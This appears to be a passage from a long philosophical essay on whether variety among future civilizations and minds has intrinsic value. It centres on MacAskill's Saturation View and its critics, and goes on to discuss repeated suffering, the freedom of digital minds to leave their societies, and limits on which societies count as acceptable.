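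Baum and Owe accept that belief in the intrinsic value of diversity may rest on intuition, but argue that much of moral philosophy does too. Evolution can also explain why people hate pain, and few conclude from this that pain isn't bad. But we know what pain is like from feeling it, and nobody feels the variety of a whole planet. An evolutionary explanation may therefore weaken confidence in the value of variety more than it weakens confidence that pain is bad.

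### Whether usefulness is really gone

The distant planet's variety is of no use to us, but it may be useful to its inhabitants, who could learn from one another's disagreements, as Bailey and Nguyen think people on Earth do. Schwitzgebel says maximizing happiness is not his reason for hoping for diversity, but he never stipulates that the inhabitants of the uniform planet are as happy as those of the diverse one.

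Even if he had, readers might not have believed it. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 people. Even when participants were told what the outcome of an action would be, they relied on their own estimates of how likely it was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgements. The work addresses research that uses cases like the trolley problem, so it is only indirect evidence about distant planets. But someone who reads that a uniform world is perfectly safe and happy may still suspect that it is fragile or boring.

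Livermore takes more care to remove these suspicions in a case called Copied Colonies. A society sends frozen embryos to other stars in vessels that will each support about a million people. Robots raise the first generation, and the colonies then continue indefinitely. Under the Identical Plan, every vessel carries genetically identical founders, which makes the vessels easier to produce, so the society can send many more. Under the Unique Plan, it sends fewer vessels, but each carries different founders.

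One reason to prefer the Unique Plan is that different populations are less likely to fail in the same way. Livermore sets this reason aside by assuming that the larger number of identical colonies more than makes up for the risk. Another reason is that colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew that people elsewhere were doing almost the same things. Livermore assumes that they do not mind, and measures their well-being by their feelings or actual preferences, so whether they ought to mind does not affect it. Under these assumptions, the Identical Plan produces more total well-being, but Livermore still thinks there is something to be said for the Unique Plan because the lives in it are more varied.

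Readers must also assume that the identical colonies stay extremely similar, which is hard to believe. Founders with the same genes would still have different accidents and fall in love with different people, and after a few centuries the colonies might have little in common. Readers who expect this will see less reason to prefer the Unique Plan, while those who still worry that identical colonies could all fail together will see more. Because these errors have opposite effects, it is hard to know how much of anyone's answer reflects the value of variety itself.

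### From three objects to a galaxy

Copied Colonies is closer to a real choice between civilizations than the example of three objects in a capsule is. Baum and Owe want one of each when there are three objects but not when there are 100, so their judgements about small collections may be a poor guide to a galaxy with billions of societies.

The choice of measure also matters much more for a galaxy than for a capsule. As with species, having more than a thousand equally common kinds of society adds almost no variety by Stirling's measure, even if there are a hundred billion societies. Someone who uses that measure could therefore be satisfied with a thousand good designs, while someone who counts kinds would want to keep inventing new ones.

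Another problem is that the variety Schwitzgebel imagines is all within a single planet. If every planet in a galaxy had the same rich mixture of species, arts and opinions, each one would satisfy all four of his hopes. To learn whether civilizations should differ from one another, we would have to ask what to hope for on a second hidden planet, given what is on the first.

Livermore imagines three people who have experiences of types X, Y and Z. In one world, each person has one experience of each type. In the other, the first person has X, Y and Z, the second has X, Y and Y, and the third has X, Z and Z. Both worlds contain three experiences of each type, but the lives differ only in the second. Livermore notes that the people could instead be towns, and they could equally be planets.

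One planet might have only farmers, another only sailors and a third only monks, or each group might be split evenly among the three planets. If farmers, sailors and monks live in much the same way in both cases, the variety of individual lives is the same, and only the variety of planets differs. Livermore thinks that the individual life is the most natural unit for measuring diversity. On that view, whether ways of life are separated or mixed hardly matters, except that it may change what the lives are like. The value of variety might then be as much a reason to have one very diverse civilization as to have many different ones.

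Suppose, however, that a founder with a hundred planets accepts all of Baum and Owe's judgements and applies them to whole civilizations. If every plan would serve the inhabitants equally well, she should establish 80 to 90 kinds of civilization and repeat a few of them. She need not care whether any of them has a long history, since a blargh has none. A designed society unlike all the others would add more variety than a settlement that closely resembled its neighbours.

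Suppose someone is choosing designs for many planets, and one design would make people much happier than the rest. Baum and Owe would both tell her to use it on nearly every planet. If it would make people only very slightly happier, one of them would still tell her to use it everywhere, but the other might accept the small loss of happiness for the sake of variety.

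## Whether copies of a good society add less value

Baum and Owe don't explain how to weigh variety against well-being. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement, has proposed a way to do this, which he developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He calls it the *Saturation View* because each additional near copy of something good adds less value than the last. *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft published in April by the research organization Forethought, gives the most detailed theory so far of why variety among future minds might matter. The theory belongs to *population ethics*, which compares outcomes with different people or different numbers of people.

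### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill starts with two worlds with the same vast number of people. In *Variety*, everyone has a very good life, but their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements differ so much that hardly any two people are alike. The best lives are only modestly better than the worst. In *Homogeneity*, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same life history.

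MacAskill thinks Variety is better. But nearly every theory of population ethics favours Homogeneity, which has more total well-being, a higher average and perfect equality. Two widely accepted principles are enough to produce this result:

- **Pareto.** If two worlds contain the same individuals, and the first is better for some of them and worse for none, the first world is better.
- **Anonymity.** If two worlds have the same number of individuals at each level of well-being, they are equally good.

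A version with three people shows how the principles combine. It needs an intermediate world, which we can call Improved Variety.

| World | Lives | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | A painter, a sailor and a monk | 10, 9 and 8 |
| Improved Variety | The same painter, sailor and monk | 10, 10 and 10 |
| Homogeneity | Three identical painters | 10, 10 and 10 |

1. Improved Variety is better for the sailor and the monk and worse for nobody. By Pareto, it is better than Variety.
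2. Improved Variety and Homogeneity each have three people at level 10. By Anonymity, they are equally good.
3. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

MacAskill replaces both principles with weaker ones that apply only when the kinds of lives stay the same. The weaker Pareto principle still supports the first step. The second step fails, because turning the sailor and the monk into painters changes the kinds of lives.

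In the original pair, the lives in Homogeneity are slightly better, so the choice doesn't test the value of variety alone. Someone who cares about variety could still choose Homogeneity if the difference in well-being were large enough. Homogeneity and Improved Variety make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the kinds of lives they contain.

Nobody has yet had to choose between diversity and greater well-being, partly because governments that enforced uniformity usually made people worse off. Digital minds could change this, because people could search for the mind that produces the most well-being on a given amount of hardware, then make enormous numbers of exact copies. Most theories imply that they should do so. MacAskill calls this implication the *monoculture problem*.

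The problem may look different if people copy a whole society. A reader's comment on MacAskill's later reply to his critics, a post also titled *The Saturation View*, points out that well-being may depend on relationships with people unlike oneself. In that case a world of identical painters would not be very happy, and the best thing to copy would be a whole community. The reader doubts that a universe full of copies of an improved Earth would be obviously worse than a more varied one. *Population ethics and the value of variety*, an online forum post, reports the opposite reaction. It describes finding it hard to care much more about a hundred identical copies of our universe than about one, but finding a hundred equally good and interestingly different universes much more appealing.

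### The first of its kind

The argument uses species and works of art as examples of *realisation value*, the special value of a kind of thing existing at all. MacAskill thinks that Michelangelo's David has more value than any replica of it, and that each further replica adds less. Similarly, the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. If species, art and achievements work like this, he argues, lives and experiences may too. He also offers a version for people who think that only well-being matters, in which David may have been special because it made a new kind of experience possible.

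A replica of David may be less valuable because it lacks the original's history, as a replica of Napoleon's hat would. It would lack that history even if it were the only replica. The thousandth visitor to the South Pole may be admired less than the first because the trip took less effort, since that visitor probably flew. Robert Falcon Scott's party arrived on foot about five weeks after Roald Amundsen's, and many people admire its journey just as much.

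Prints are a better test, because every impression Dürer took from a woodblock is an original and they all have much the same history. Losing the only impression would still be worse than losing one of two hundred. This gives some support to realisation value, although losing the only impression would also mean nobody could see the picture again.

Realisation value is very different from the usual reasons for preserving species. Unlike Cohen's bias, it is mainly a reason to create new kinds, and it gives no special importance to the last member of an old one. In the Saturation View, past members of a kind count as much as present ones. MacAskill says that if exact replicas of an Egyptian society had already existed trillions of times, creating some new form of life would be more valuable than creating another replica. Similarly, the extinction of George's species meant that there would be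 no more snails of that kind, but it did not undo the species' very long existence before he died.

Not everything new seems to matter, however. In a comment on the forum version of MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), JKM imagines a polar bear walking a route no polar bear has taken before. The walk feels exactly like any other, and JKM does not care that it is new. This is compatible with the Saturation View, because the bear has no new type of experience. But a great deal then depends on which differences count as differences of type, the question Heyd raised with his supermarket example.

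How much value repetition adds also seems to depend on what is repeated. *Population ethics and the value of variety* describes cases in which people lose their memory between two similar experiences. Eating the same ice cream twice seems about twice as good as eating it once. Seeing a great film twice is less clear, and a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and wrote it again would find this horrifying. If so, the meals in a copied society might keep more of their value than the music, since the composers in each copy would be writing the same songs.

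### Explaining the preference away

Variety is usually useful because people who live differently can learn from one another, so a preference for Variety over Homogeneity might be a habit that persists where variety has no use. The preference might also be a form of caution, because if we do not know which lives are best, a varied world is more likely to contain some of them. Including one object of each kind was the cautious choice for Baum and Owe's capsule for the same reason.

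MacAskill accepts that both explanations have some force, but thinks neither removes the preference entirely. He imagines a moment of love or insight so wonderful that a person would give up years of ordinary happiness for it, and a second moment that is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce. The imagined world therefore consists of almost endless repetitions of the second moment, and nobody ever experiences the first. This feels to MacAskill like a tremendous loss.

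The example deals fairly well with the explanation that people like variety out of caution, since it specifies which moment is better. It is less effective against the first explanation, habit, which could also make people feel a loss here.

He also argues from what people want in their own lives. He thinks most people who could live for an extremely long time would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they could never get bored. Some philosophers hold that an impartial person should judge an outcome by imagining living through every life in it, one after another. If they are right, wanting variety within a life is at least some reason to want it across lives.

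Paolo Lammens, another commenter on MacAskill's forum post, doubts that anyone can imagine never getting bored. People who reject the endless repetition may still be imagining some boredom, although there is none in the example. They would then be counting the harm of boredom twice, because the stated level of well-being already includes any harm that repetition does.

People also do not want variety in everything. A commenter on *Population ethics and the value of variety* observes that someone who has been married for ten years often values another ten years with the same person more than ten with somebody new. The commenter suggests that, by the same reasoning, it might be better for two people to practise the same religion than different ones. The argument from a single life would then support variety in experiences such as reading and travel, but uniformity in some of the things that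 make societies different.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that MacAskill misunderstands why variety matters. Following Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill, it argues that people develop by meeting unfamiliar situations, and that no theorist can work out in advance which lives are worth living, since people learn this only by trying them. On this view, people need variety to discover what is valuable, and variety is not an end in itself.

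This is a good reason to want many different societies while there is still something to discover. It does not explain why anyone would prefer Improved Variety to Homogeneity if every life in both is certain to be excellent. Cosmos Institute could reply that nobody will ever be certain of this. That may be true, but its argument then leaves open whether variety would matter if we were certain.

### How the Saturation View adds up value

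The theory needs a way to determine how similar two experiences are and how much value a repeated experience loses. MacAskill's draft does this in five steps.

1. **Types.** Experiences fall into types according to their character, such as whether they involve joy or awe, sight or touch, and what they are about. How good an experience is does not affect its type.
2. **Distance.** Similar types are close together and dissimilar types are far apart, so the types form a kind of landscape.
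3. **Intensity.** A good experience adds intensity, in proportion to its well-being, at its own place in the landscape and at nearby places.
4. **Saturation.** A function turns the intensity at each place into value. The function is *concave*, meaning that each extra unit of intensity adds less than the one before, and *bounded*, meaning that the value approaches a ceiling without ever reaching it.
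5. **Total.** The value of a world is the sum of the values at all the places. Bad experiences go through the same steps separately, and one subtracts their total.

MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel under many tiny lights. Each new experience sends current to the light above its own colour and to the lights around it. The first few experiences of a similar colour make that part of the wheel much brighter, and later ones make less and less difference.

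If the types are too far apart to affect one another, the calculation is simple. One applies the saturation function *f* to the well-being *x* in each type and adds up the results:

*V* = *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *f*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *f*(*x*<sub>n</sub>)

The table uses *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 10), an illustrative function under which no single type can ever be worth more than 1.

| World | Total well-being | Value of each type | Value of the world |
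|---|---|---|---|
| One type with 100 units | 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ten types with 10 units each | 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Ten types with 1 unit each | 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The first two worlds contain the same amount of well-being, but the second is five and a half times as valuable. The third has a tenth as much well-being as the first but is equally valuable.

This way of counting also avoids a problem with Stirling's measure, which hardly rises once there are a thousand equally common kinds. Under this formula, a thousand separate kinds with 10 units each are worth 500, and ten thousand are worth 5,000. Someone who thinks losing most kinds of life would be a terrible loss of variety can therefore use a formula like this one.

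In MacAskill's own toy model, similar types can affect one another. The model has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The centre type covers experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight cover everything else. An experience of an outer type spreads its well-being equally over its own cell and all neighbouring cells, including diagonal ones. The saturation function is *x*/(*x* + 1), so each cell's contribution can approach but never reach 1.

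A type in the middle of one side of the grid reaches six cells, and a type in a corner reaches four. A monoculture of either type is therefore always worth less than 6, however much well-being it contains, while a varied world can approach 9. For example, 900 units of well-being in a single side type are worth 5.96, while the same amount spread equally over the eight outer types is worth 8.90. Doubling the monoculture's well-being to 1,800 units raises its value only to 5.98.

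The toy model greatly exaggerates how much of the maximum value each type can provide. MacAskill thinks that approaching that maximum might take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so any one type could provide only a tiny part of it.

### How many copies are too many?

MacAskill prefers a version he calls *soft saturation*, in which value stays nearly proportional to well-being until near copies become very numerous. One function he suggests is proportional to within about one part in 10,000 even halfway to its ceiling. In ordinary situations, then, the view gives much the same results as adding up well-being.

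Whether copies add less value matters a great deal to a founder. Suppose the best design for a society produces one unit of well-being per planet, the other designs produce 1 per cent less, and each design produces a different type of experience. Suppose also that *x* units of one type have a value of *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), which reaches half its maximum at a million units. If the founder has 100 planets, using the best design on all of them is about 1 per cent better than using a different one of the other designs on each. If she has 100 billion planets, dividing them equally among a thousand of the other designs is about 990 times better than using only the best.

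The answer depends on the figure of one million, which is invented. MacAskill does not say how many near copies it takes to saturate a type, though he mentions trillions of trillions of trillions as a possibility. If saturation begins very late, then on his theory filling a galaxy with copies of one society would lose almost no value.

On a different theory, even a second exact copy adds nothing. MacAskill's replies discuss "Answer to Job", a story by Scott Alexander in which God says that two people with exactly the same blissful experience are just one person. On that theory, a copy still counts in full if one background object is a slightly different shade, so the best future might contain a vast number of lives that differ only trivially. The Saturation View treats exact copies and very near copies alike. Each adds almost as much value as the original while there are few of them, and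 very little once there are enough. Giving each of a thousand copies of a society its own flag would therefore not make them count as different societies.

The view's results depend on its map of types, and MacAskill admits that he has not based the map on independent facts. He asks readers to treat it for now as mathematics that produces the judgements he wants. Cosmos Institute objects that if theorists draw the map to fit their own intuitions, the calculation can only return those intuitions.

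The worry is clearest in how the theory treats the *Repugnant Conclusion*, which says that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any utopia. Adding up well-being leads to this conclusion, but the Saturation View avoids it by assuming that barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the landscape. In the comments on MacAskill's forum post, Lammens calls this assumption an ad hoc patch, because barely good lives might be even more diverse than excellent ones. The draft argues that some experiences, such as a flash of creative insight, cannot be barely good. It also defends the assumption partly by pointing to its results.

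MacAskill treats the theory's success with such problems as an argument for valuing variety. But JKM points out that this success is a reason to adopt the theory, which is not quite the same as evidence that variety matters.

### From experiences to societies

The Saturation View does not directly value variety among societies, because its types are normally types of experience. Forethought's short version of *The Saturation View* says the types could be whole lives instead. The full draft leans against this, because the view would then favour helping people with unusual lives over people with common lives, even if those with common lives were worse off and would gain more.

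Under the theory, some differences between societies therefore don't affect how much value they add. Suppose one society elects its government and another has a hereditary king, but people in both have much the same work, meals, friendships and music. Their experiences are close together in the landscape, so the second society adds about as much value as a copy of the first. The political difference counts only if it changes what people experience, as it might if voting feels very unlike swearing loyalty to a king.

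History counts in the same indirect way. The settlement's people celebrate festivals that are centuries old. If the planners of the designed society gave its members false memories of equally old festivals, celebrating them might feel the same, and the two celebrations would then have equal value under the theory.

Identical societies can also contain varied experiences. Suppose there are ten very different types of experience, and ten planets that each produce 10 units of well-being. In one plan, each planet specializes in a different type. In the other, all ten planets are identical, and each has 1 unit of every type. Both plans produce 10 units of each type, so by the formula in the table both are worth 5.0. Like Livermore's heteric welfarism, the theory gives no reason to prefer ten different civilizations to ten copies of a mixed one.

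This partly supports the reader who saw little wrong with copying an improved Earth. If that Earth contained a great range of experience, the first copies would be very valuable, but no copy would add anything outside that range. MacAskill says that even a highly diverse future would achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all its lives were human-inspired and none resembled those of AIs or aliens. So on this theory, it might eventually be best to create some very strange societies for the experiences in them.

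Someone could make the theory favour variety among civilizations by treating each type of society as one place in the landscape and adding up the well-being of everyone in societies of that type. But this brings back the problem with whole lives on a larger scale. With the function *x*/(*x* + 10), one extra unit of well-being is worth over 90 times as much in a unique society that has 1 unit as in a type that already has 100. The same food aid would count for far more in a famine in the unique society than in a famine in one of the copies, although the hungry people need it equally.

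Even if experiences remain the units, the value of a new society depends on what exists elsewhere. If enough distant aliens already have similar experiences, a happy new society adds very little. Tobias Häberli, commenting on MacAskill's forum post, finds this very hard to accept, particularly because people may never be able to find out about the aliens. MacAskill replies in the draft that any theory that values variety must have this implication, since whether something adds variety depends on what else exists. He adds that aliens would rarely have experiences close enough to ours to matter. This second reply weakens the objection if there are a few alien civilizations, but not if there are an extremely large number of them.

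An infinite universe might already have saturated every type, in which case nothing anyone did could improve it. MacAskill leans towards using a number system that includes infinitely small quantities, so that a new happy life would still make such a universe better. But the improvement would be infinitely small, which may not help a founder decide whether the effort is worthwhile.

The theory might also give societies a reason to coordinate. If many future beings each look for the best possible life, they may all choose the same one and create a monoculture that none of them wanted. MacAskill suggests that beings who value variety might prefer to agree that different groups will live very differently. Some of them might then have to accept a slightly worse life than the one they would have chosen, whereas villagers who want to keep their language would all gain from cooperating.

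### Better for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes the universe more varied, but makes some particular person's life worse and no one's better.

The claim that someone becomes worse off assumes that the same people exist in both worlds. If the monk in Variety and the corresponding copy of the painter in Homogeneity are different people, neither is better or worse off than they would be in the other world, as in Parfit's non-identity problem. The claim that no one benefits does not need this assumption, so it is the more serious part of the objection.

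MacAskill replies that the value of variety concerns the pattern of value in the world, not benefits to each person. He adds that anyone who rules out such claims must also deny that nature, art or knowledge matters apart from well-being. This is correct, but it will not persuade people who hold a person-affecting view. Weinstock and Barry, who asked for whom a world with more cultures is richer, could ask the same about a universe with more types of experience.

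The second reply returns to the comparison with a single life. Someone who chooses many different experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments of her life worse than they could have been. MacAskill thinks this is no objection to her choice, because her life as a whole is richer. But she gets to enjoy that richer life, while nobody in Variety enjoys the whole universe. MacAskill answers that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life. He calls this a poetic way of putting the thought, and few people who share Thornley's worry are likely to accept it.

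*The Reified Referent* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops Thornley's objection with an example. Two people live in sealed rooms and will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other world, both eat the meal. The experiences are equally good, so neither person has reason to prefer one world to the other. Yet the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher. The post argues that this makes sense only if we imagine an observer who looks at both rooms and likes variety. It calls this observer a *reified referent*, meaning a nonexistent being that our language leads us to treat as someone whose preferences count.

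With only two people, the view implies only an extremely weak preference. If each experience is worth one unit and *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1,000,000), the world with the massage is better by about one part in a million. But the post's objection applies to any preference between the two worlds, however weak.

The post proposes rejecting any claim about value that cannot be restated in terms of what some being feels or will feel. The claim that biodiversity is valuable fails this test, because no lizard knows that it is the last of its species, so its rarity is not part of its experience. The same was true of George the snail. Defenders of species infer from his case that something besides harm to individuals must matter, while the post concludes that the extinction adds nothing bad. The sealed rooms make the post's conclusion more attractive, but people who already regret extinctions that harm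 nobody can reasonably say that the test is too narrow.

The test also excludes the value of truth for its own sake, which the post accepts. It may even exclude total well-being, since nobody feels a total. The post answers that adding up well-being is like counting votes, while valuing variety gives whoever counts them an extra vote. A commenter replies that someone still has to decide whether to add, average or put the worst-off first, and that no experience settles this. The post concedes that the problem is puzzling.

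Another of the post's arguments is that nobody ever proposes an ugly impersonal value, which suggests that impersonal values are just things people enjoy contemplating. Retribution may be a counterexample, since some people think a murderer ought to suffer even if this helps no one, and that is not an especially pleasant thought.

The Saturation View can also favour giving more to people who already have plenty. A commenter, Vitalik, imagined a billion people with equally good, fairly ordinary lives. The view might favour giving all of any extra resources to one person, because the world had no tycoons yet. MacAskill concedes that this can happen, but only if wealth changes the character of the tycoon's life and not just how well it goes. If variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement on this view. He compares the case to preferring an unequal world with great art over an equal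 world with none.

### Repeated suffering

If a second copy of a joy adds slightly less good than the first, a second copy of a torment might add slightly less bad. MacAskill compares two hells with equal populations. In Diverse Hell, everyone suffers a different torture, and some suffer slightly more than others. In Uniform Hell, everyone is an exact copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. MacAskill is inclined to think Diverse Hell is worse, even though it contains slightly less suffering, but he is less sure about this than about Variety and Homogeneity.

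Many people will not share this inclination. The more serious problem, which MacAskill calls "cheap suffering", arises when a world already contains so much of one type of suffering that adding more barely increases the total badness. Suppose a world contains 1,000 units of one type of suffering, and someone adds 1,000 more. With the function *x*/(*x* + 10), the total badness rises only from 0.990 to 0.995. A tenth of a unit of a new type of mild pleasure would add 0.0099, about twice as much as the extra suffering subtracts. The theory therefore implies that adding both would improve the world.

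Suffering is no less bad for the people who experience it because others have already suffered in the same way. The result is especially worrying for copied societies, because if the original contained misery, further copies would eventually add almost nothing to the total badness, however many more people were miserable.

One could apply saturation only to good experiences and let suffering add up without a ceiling. But the worst possible future could then be far worse than the best possible future is good. A tiny chance of preventing a large enough amount of suffering could outweigh a near certainty of utopia, and MacAskill designed the theory partly to avoid such gambles. He could instead set the ceiling on badness astronomically high, so that additional suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near copies. He accepts that the problem would still exist in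 principle, and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

In his published replies, MacAskill adds that the theory need not rank Diverse Hell below Uniform Hell. It could recognize many types of good experience but only one type of bad experience, so variety among torments would make no difference. This deals with the comparison between the two hells, but if suffering still saturates, every torment would make every other torment count for less, including torments of completely different kinds.

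## Civilizations with members and values of their own

Repeated suffering is a problem because people matter in themselves, as well as for the variety they add to the world. This also matters when we decide which civilizations to preserve. The members of a civilization may want to leave it, and their values may be cruel. Preserving a snail species raises neither concern, because keeping the species going wrongs no snail and snails have no moral opinions.

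### When members want to leave

If the reason to preserve a civilization is what it does for its members, that reason ends when they all freely leave, just as the reason to keep a school open ends when it has no more pupils. That reason also doesn't justify forcing members to stay.

Habermas, who denied that a state can preserve cultures as it preserves species, makes a similar distinction. According to *Critical Theory and the Struggle for Recognition*, he accepts special rights that protect a group from discrimination by other groups but rejects rights that preserve it against its own members. The article replies that the two purposes are connected and that preserving a group's identity can be legitimate if people are free to leave. For example, a society might tax its members to pay for theatres in its own language, even if some of them would rather keep the money, as long as they can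 move elsewhere.

In an essay in the book by Taylor and colleagues, the philosopher K. Anthony Appiah denies that a state may aim to keep a culture alive for indefinitely many generations. He says group identities come with "scripts", or ideas about how a proper member behaves, and worries that official recognition can tie people to them too tightly. Anyone who wanted to keep a thousand civilizations different from one another would be tempted to hold people to their scripts, because those who depart from them often borrow from their neighbours.

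Freedom to leave also requires more than permission, because a digital mind can go only where someone will run it, and it needs honest information about other societies. In the designed society, if the planners gave everyone a temperament so contented that nobody thinks of leaving, the fact that everyone stays is little evidence that the society is good, since they would also stay in a much worse one.

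Suppose a digital society of one million people votes on whether to merge with a neighbour of one billion. Merging means moving to the neighbour's computers and adopting its language and laws. The vote is 800,000 in favour and 200,000 against.

The vote entitles the 800,000 to leave, but it doesn't show that the society should close, because the other 200,000 still depend on it. A society of that size can have schools, newspapers and orchestras. Those who stay will lose friends and colleagues, and they may be owed help for that, such as a fair share of the computers, but the loss doesn't entitle them to make the others stay. If the vote had been unanimous, there might still be reasons to keep an archive, as there are when everyone freely leaves a culture, but not to overrule the members.

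If someone leaving a society were copied so that the copy could continue it, the copy would want to leave as much as the original does, and forcing it to stay would be just as wrong. The operator could alter the copies to make them want to stay, but that would be creating people with convenient wishes for the sake of someone else's collection. Copying works better for people who are torn between the two societies and would be glad to live in both.

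Digital minds might also literally merge. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković 2019) describes minds, based on those in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, that send copies of themselves on long journeys and later combine the willing copies. A majority can decide to give up its society's separate laws, but not to make a dissenter's mind part of someone else's.

### Moral disagreement and Nazis

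Schwitzgebel hopes that the inhabitants of his distant planet will disagree about ethics, but he sets limits. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, he adds "Nazis not welcome" to his summary of Bailey and Nguyen's view, and hopes that his aliens will not fight "genocidally". These limits are sensible, but he does not explain how they fit with his claim that diversity in general is valuable. Perhaps a Nazi society does harm that far outweighs the value of the variety it adds, or perhaps that kind of variety has no value.

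The example of the Nazis makes these explanations hard to tell apart, because the Nazis murdered millions of people and destroyed whole communities. Suppose the members of an isolated society believe themselves superior to every other people, but have never met any and never will. They treat one another well. If harm is the only problem with supremacist values, this society is a welcome addition to the range of civilizations. Anyone who would rather it had different values must think that some beliefs are bad even when they hurt nobody.

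*Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor* (Nguyen and Bailey 2025), an outline of an unfinished paper, defends a much narrower moral diversity. It contrasts the moral warrior, who is quick to anger at injustice, with the empathetic person, who is quick to forgive. Each tends to overlook reasons that the other notices, so a community may do better with both. Neo-Nazis appear in the outline as a problem about which such people disagree, since one would forgive them and the other would have nothing to do with them. Nguyen and Bailey caution that they offer no conclusive argument.

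Some psychologists doubt that anyone can coherently want moral diversity. Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2003), in *Differentiating diversities*, point out that people who regard gender equality as a moral truth think everyone should accept it, so it would be odd for them to prefer a world where many people reject it. Their argument seems right about values that people think everyone should hold. It is less convincing about priorities, since a civil rights lawyer can be glad that other people devote themselves to music. One can also want people to be free to reject equality while hoping that none do.

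Haidt and colleagues also surveyed students at the University of Virginia, first 32 members of a fraternity and then 39 students who did not belong to one. Participants rated how much diversity they wanted in the university, in a ten-person seminar and in a roommate, from 0 (just like me) to 9 (as different as possible). The table gives some average ratings from the second group.

| Kind of difference | University | Seminar | Roommate |
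|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 6.79 | 7.05 | 4.41 |
| Religion | 6.59 | 7.08 | 4.87 |
| Views on abortion | 5.33 | 5.44 | 3.69 |
| Views on gun control | 4.51 | 5.51 | 3.64 |

In a third study, which did not use the word "diversity", 248 students read facts about a stranger and rated how each would affect their wish to work with that person on a class project, or to go on a date. Differences in race, religion and social class hardly affected the choice of a study partner, but differences over abortion, gay rights and politics made the stranger less appealing. Students were pickier about dates, and 58 per cent of the white students said learning a date was Black would make them more reluctant to go.

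Students wanted more diversity in the seminar than in the university, although the researchers had expected them to want the most where they would have the least contact with it. The researchers suggest that a seminar may be a "middle distance" at which differences are interesting without being threatening.

These were hypothetical choices by students at one American university, and the researchers say they have not shown that moral diversity is bad. Haidt later argued that universities need more diversity of viewpoint, a position he discusses in *How not to improve the moral ecology of campus*. The studies also measured whom people want near them, not what they think should exist. A student who would hate to share a room with a fierce opponent of gun control may not object to the existence of a planet where everyone holds that view. But discomfort about living among people with other values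 could easily influence her judgement of a distant society, even though she would never live there.

### Different kinds of agony

Baum and Owe generally prefer variety, but they hesitate when everything in the collection is bad. They imagine that their space capsule has to carry three people in excruciating pain, and ask whether it would be better for all three to suffer the same kind of pain or for each to suffer a different kind. They tentatively prefer one kind, because the existence of another kind of pain may itself be bad.

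If they are right, variety makes bad things worse. Their reason cannot be that one kind of pain would be easier to treat, since nobody will ever open the capsule. But it seems at least as reasonable to be indifferent to whether the three people have the same pain or different ones, since this doesn't change how much each of them hurts. On either view, when a civilization invents a new method of torture, the method's novelty adds nothing good to the world.

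This is compatible with their preference for a racially diverse group of bank robbers. The robbers' races have nothing to do with what makes them bad, so racial diversity doesn't make their wickedness more varied. Similarly, if two tyrannies have to exist, it may be better for them to have different music, but not different secret police.

*The Reified Referent* raises the practical worry that valuing variety may encourage people to widen the range of suffering as well as happiness. People who start many unusual societies in search of new experiences may create some terrible ones by mistake, particularly if they cannot predict what strange new minds will feel.

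### Who decides which societies are acceptable?

One response to these problems is to count variety only among acceptable societies. Nazi Germany would then contribute nothing, and nobody would have to say that a new form of slavery improves the world in one respect.

But if the limit applies to whole societies, it excludes too much. Most people would now call ancient Athenian slavery unacceptable, yet they are glad that Athenian tragedy existed. Applying the limit to practices would be better, because a society's plays could then add valuable variety even though its slavery adds none.

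However, good and bad practices are not always separable. Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child alone and miserable in a dark room. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* argues that people who think Omelas should not exist should also reconsider their support for settling space, because almost any realistic outcome would be worse than Omelas. If this is right, a limit strict enough to rule out Omelas would also rule out nearly every future civilization, leaving very little variety to value. A looser limit would allow Omelas, but the child could fairly object that variety does not justify their suffering.

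Somebody also has to set the limit. Amy Gutmann, who edited the book by Taylor and colleagues, asks whether a liberal democracy should respect cultures that believe in their own racial superiority and, if not, what the moral limits on such respect are. A democracy can debate the question and pass laws for its own territory, but no institution has that authority over many civilizations. If the most powerful civilization sets the limit, it may reject others just because they are unfamiliar, and each exclusion will leave the remaining civilizations more like the powerful one. If each civilization judges itself instead, those that practice slavery will approve of it.

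A limit on what people do to one another is probably easier to defend than a list of approved values. Societies with very different ideas of a good life could agree that nobody may kill or enslave people, or prevent them from leaving. Such a limit would allow the isolated supremacists, which some people will think is a mistake. It would also leave difficult cases unresolved, such as children who are too young to leave a very strict religious society.

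The limit has to protect outsiders too. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) reports the philosopher Phil Torres's example of a space colony that decides to eliminate suffering by killing everything that can suffer. The colonists might be kind to one another, let anyone leave, and act entirely out of compassion.

### Civilizations that absorb others

The brown tree snake reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. Conservationists trap and poison the snakes, though they don't think the snakes have done anything wrong. A civilization that spreads from planet to planet could reduce variety in much the same way, but its members have rights, and so do the people it absorbs.

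If a civilization spreads by conquest, its victims may defend themselves and others may help them. Conquest would be just as wrong if the victims were exactly like their conquerors, so the case for resisting it doesn't depend on the value of variety.

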